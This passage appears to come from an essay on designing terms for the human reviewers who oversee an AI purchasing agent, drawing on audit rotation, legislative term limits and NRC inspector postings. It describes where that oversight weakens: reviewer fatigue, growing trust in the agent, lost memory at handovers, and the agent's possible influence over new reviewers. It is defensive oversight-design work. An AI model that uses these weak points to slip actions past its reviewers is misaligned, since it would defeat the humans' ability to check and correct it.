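Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) reached a different conclusion in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, using data from China. They counted audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require before a company publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the new partner's first year, which fits the fresh-eyes argument, and also in the departing partner's last year. A partner who knows a successor will soon review the files has a reason to put them in order. If reviewers respond the same way, a fixed end date will bring in someone new and also make the departing reviewer more careful before leaving.

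The two studies cover different countries and measure quality differently, so neither refutes the other. The American firms also used "shadowing" to prepare for the change before the lead partner left. An earlier version of the American study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that early rotations and changes of audit firm were more disruptive than mandatory rotations, and more likely to affect quality. A new partner usually inherits the firm's files and much of its team, so less knowledge is lost, but the new partner's view is also less fresh. An FDA investigator has less of this continuity, which may be why rotation seemed to matter more at the FDA.

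### Legislators with term limits

In the early 1990s, 21 American states adopted limits on how long legislators could serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi, Powell and Moncrief, 2006) reports a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, which found that term limits increased the influence of governors and government agencies and weakened party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier survey by three of the same researchers had found a shift towards governors and "possibly" legislative staff. The evidence that power moves to the executive is therefore firmer than the evidence that it moves to permanent staff. Both surveys rely on legislators' impressions of who had influence.

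The purchasing agent resembles both a legislature's staff and the executive. It prepares the material that reviewers read, carries out their decisions, and remains after they leave. Very short terms would probably increase its influence even if it had no aim of its own, because each new reviewer would depend on it to explain how things work. A company has an advantage over a legislature because it can withdraw the agent's permissions in minutes.

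### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent almost 50 years trying to get the benefits of both long and short service. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they work full-time and get to know the equipment and the staff. Congress worried early on that they would lose their objectivity. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, recounts most of the changes to the limit on their time at one site:

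| Date | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Protecting objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house |
| 1984 | None fixed | Advice from Congress's auditors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look |
| 1997–98 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Saving $1.75 million in moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* (1983) recommended encouraging resident inspectors to move without requiring them to. Inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to know a plant well. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems. GAO interviewed only 21 inspectors, not chosen at random, and acknowledged that the NRC had limited ways to test objectivity.

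For many inspectors, the limit made little difference. In November 1997, junior residents had been at their current site for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1. If everyone had served the full five years and arrivals had been evenly spaced, the average would have been 2.5. That year, 22% of residents left the programme, twice the rate of 1994. A company that sets a twelve-month term should check how many reviewers complete it.

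The NRC passes on knowledge by having outgoing and incoming inspectors overlap. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) calls for at least a week together at the plant and a signed checklist within 60 days of arrival. The newcomer reads two years of inspection reports and reviews every open item, and an incoming senior resident also discusses possible findings that aren't yet official. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) suggests about three months of overlap at certain nuclear fuel plants, while noting that sudden departures can make this impossible. Power plants must have at least two residents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), so one can usually stay when the other leaves.

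To keep long-serving inspectors objective, NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires each resident inspector to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. A manager must also watch each inspector at work once a year, where practical, and assess their objectivity in the annual appraisal. Objectivity here means avoiding antagonism as well as partiality. One resident told GAO that seeing other plants helps an inspector judge, for example, whether a plant is clean enough.

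When the NRC extended the limit to ten years, its staff argued that these safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). Yet *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports a red rating for 2025 on the measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". Aird attributes the rating to a government shutdown and expects it to recover. The explanation is plausible, but it also suggests that outside visits are easy to drop when time is short.

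Longer terms may not fill the posts either. NRC's *Benchmarking* found that the Department of Energy sets no term limit for similar staff, most of whom stay at one facility for their whole career, and still has trouble filling the jobs. The decision memo, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), calls for an assessment of the change's effect on recruitment and retention, but not on objectivity. The NRC's arrangement is therefore a useful model for combining overlap, pairing and outside visits, but it doesn't prove that ten-year terms are safe.

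### Staggered terms

A company can avoid losing all its reviewers' memory of past rulings at once by replacing the reviewers one at a time. Suppose the purchasing agent had started with four part-time reviewers, A to D, who shared the work. One leaves every quarter, and each replacement serves 12 months. The original four must serve 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, because if they all served 12, they would all leave together.

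| End of month | Leaves | Stay | Joins | Original reviewers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B, C, D | E | 3 |
| 6 | B | C, D, E | F | 2 |
| 9 | C | D, E, F | G | 1 |
| 12 | D | E, F, G | H | 0 |

If four reviewers serve twelve-month terms and one is replaced each quarter, three people at every change remember the previous quarter, but after a year nobody remembers the first one. More generally, if n reviewers serve evenly staggered terms of T months, the last reviewer who was serving when a ruling was made will leave between T − T/n and T months later. In the four-reviewer example, that is nine to twelve months.

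When the forged Calder Pumps email arrived in month 5, the newest reviewer would have been E, who would have left at the end of month 15. Harrow Tools' letter comes just after that, in month 16, and the telephone rule is due for its yearly review in month 17. Staggering would have kept someone who remembered the email among the reviewers for nine months longer than three-month postings did, but they would still have needed the register. With 24-month terms, a reviewer who saw the email would still have been serving on both dates.

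Staggering also lets reviewers serve longer without handling more requests, since a reviewer who does a quarter of the work for twelve months handles about as many as one who does all of it for three. The longer term therefore needn't reduce scrutiny further if scrutiny falls with the number of requests handled, but it still will if scrutiny falls because the reviewer comes to trust the agent over time.

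Reviewers who divide the work also see only their own share of the requests. If B had refused the Calder Pumps payment and told nobody, B would have left a month later without any other reviewer knowing about the refusal. The four would need to discuss new rulings regularly, perhaps for half an hour a week. But they could also pass on bad habits in these meetings, as in the experiments where an exaggerated standard outlasted the people who had introduced it.

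### Pairs and outside reviewers

Two reviewers can examine the same request instead of dividing the work. If their twelve-month terms start six months apart, each newcomer works beside someone with six months' experience. Pairing takes twice as much staff time, so it makes most sense for payments to new accounts and other actions that are hard to undo. One reviewer could come from finance and the other from purchasing, so that the company hears both departments' concerns on each request instead of alternating between them as American banks do with state and federal supervisors. But two people who work together every day can start to miss the same problems.

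An outside reviewer, perhaps from another department, is less likely to share them. Once a quarter, this person could judge 20 recent decisions from the facts alone, then read the past rulings and say whether they change the answer. Reading the rulings afterwards prevents the outsider from reporting a mistake where the regular reviewer had a good reason. If the outsider would have refused a payment that the team approved, and finds nothing in the register to justify it, the team should reconsider the approval.

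Outside reviewers work best as a check on the regular ones. They can notice that everyone on the team has stopped asking which telephone number a colleague used. They are unlikely to catch a rare forgery, because they don't know the suppliers and 20 decisions a quarter is far too small a sample.

### A permanent registrar

The company could also appoint a registrar, who keeps the decision register for years but never rules on requests. The registrar would check that every ruling is recorded, maintain the index, arrange handovers, and tell reviewers when a new decision seems to contradict an old one. For one purchasing agent, this might take a few hours a week. The company could then change reviewers as often as needed to keep their reviews careful, because the registrar would still know why the telephone rule exists and which former reviewer to ring about it.

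The obvious risk is that the registrar ends up making the decisions. A new reviewer with a supplier waiting on the phone will be tempted to ask the registrar what to do, and a registrar who has worked with eight previous reviewers will have an opinion. The registrar also influences decisions by choosing which rulings to point out. The surveys of legislators offer only tentative evidence that permanent staff gain power in this way.

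A few limits would reduce it. The registrar can say what earlier reviewers decided and why, but shouldn't recommend an answer. The register must let reviewers search it themselves and prevent everyone, including the registrar, from changing or deleting entries. The outside reviewer can check whether the registrar overlooked a relevant ruling in any of the 20 cases. The agent shouldn't do the registrar's job, for the same reasons it shouldn't keep the register.

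Registrars leave too, so a deputy should do the job for one week a month. The company should also avoid replacing the registrar in the same quarter as an experienced reviewer.

### When to lengthen or shorten terms

A simple calculation shows how the main considerations fit together. Suppose each change of reviewer costs K, in staff time and in mistakes while the newcomer learns. Suppose also that losses from fading scrutiny start at zero and rise by c for every month the reviewer stays. Over a term of T months, the average monthly cost is

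K/T + cT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2K/c). With invented values of K = $7,200 and c = $100, the best term is 12 months. The table compares this with a company whose better register cuts the cost of a change to a quarter, and with one where scrutiny fades four times as fast:

| Term | Starting case | Better register (K = $1,800) | Faster decline (c = $400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2,550 | $750 | $3,000 |
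| 6 months | $1,500 | $600 | $2,400 |
| 12 months | $1,200 | $750 | $3,000 |
| 18 months | $1,300 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 24 months | $1,500 | $1,275 | $5,100 |

Shorter terms are therefore better if the register is good, because newcomers lose less, or if scrutiny declines rapidly. If the register is poor, longer terms are better until the company improves it. The exact length matters fairly little. In the starting case, an 18-month term costs only 8% more than a 12-month term, although a 3-month term costs more than twice as much as the 12-month term.

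A high rate of borderline requests usually favours longer terms, because newcomers most need to know the earlier rulings when deciding these requests. But borderline requests also give a tired reviewer more chances to make a serious mistake, and if K and c both doubled, the best term would stay the same. Shorter terms are better suited to work where nearly every request is routine, because a handover loses less history and reviewers have more opportunity to approve requests without reading them.

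Replacing a reviewer helps only if their performance declines over weeks or months. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers who had handled 50 or more requests in a session blocked far fewer of the planted commands than testers early in a session. If a reviewer recovers by the next morning, the company needs to provide breaks and assign fewer requests per day, because a new reviewer every quarter would soon have the same problem each afternoon.

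The company can use tests it already has reason to run to estimate how much scrutiny declines during a term and how much is lost when a reviewer is replaced. It can measure the decline with planted requests, and the loss with blind repeat tests that compare reviewers' first month with their sixth. For the purchasing agent, a sensible starting point would be four part-time reviewers on staggered twelve-month terms, a registrar, and a quarterly outside review. If reviewers still miss few planted requests in their last quarter, the company can try 18-month terms. If they miss many more than they did at the start, it should first check whether the misses come at the end of long days.
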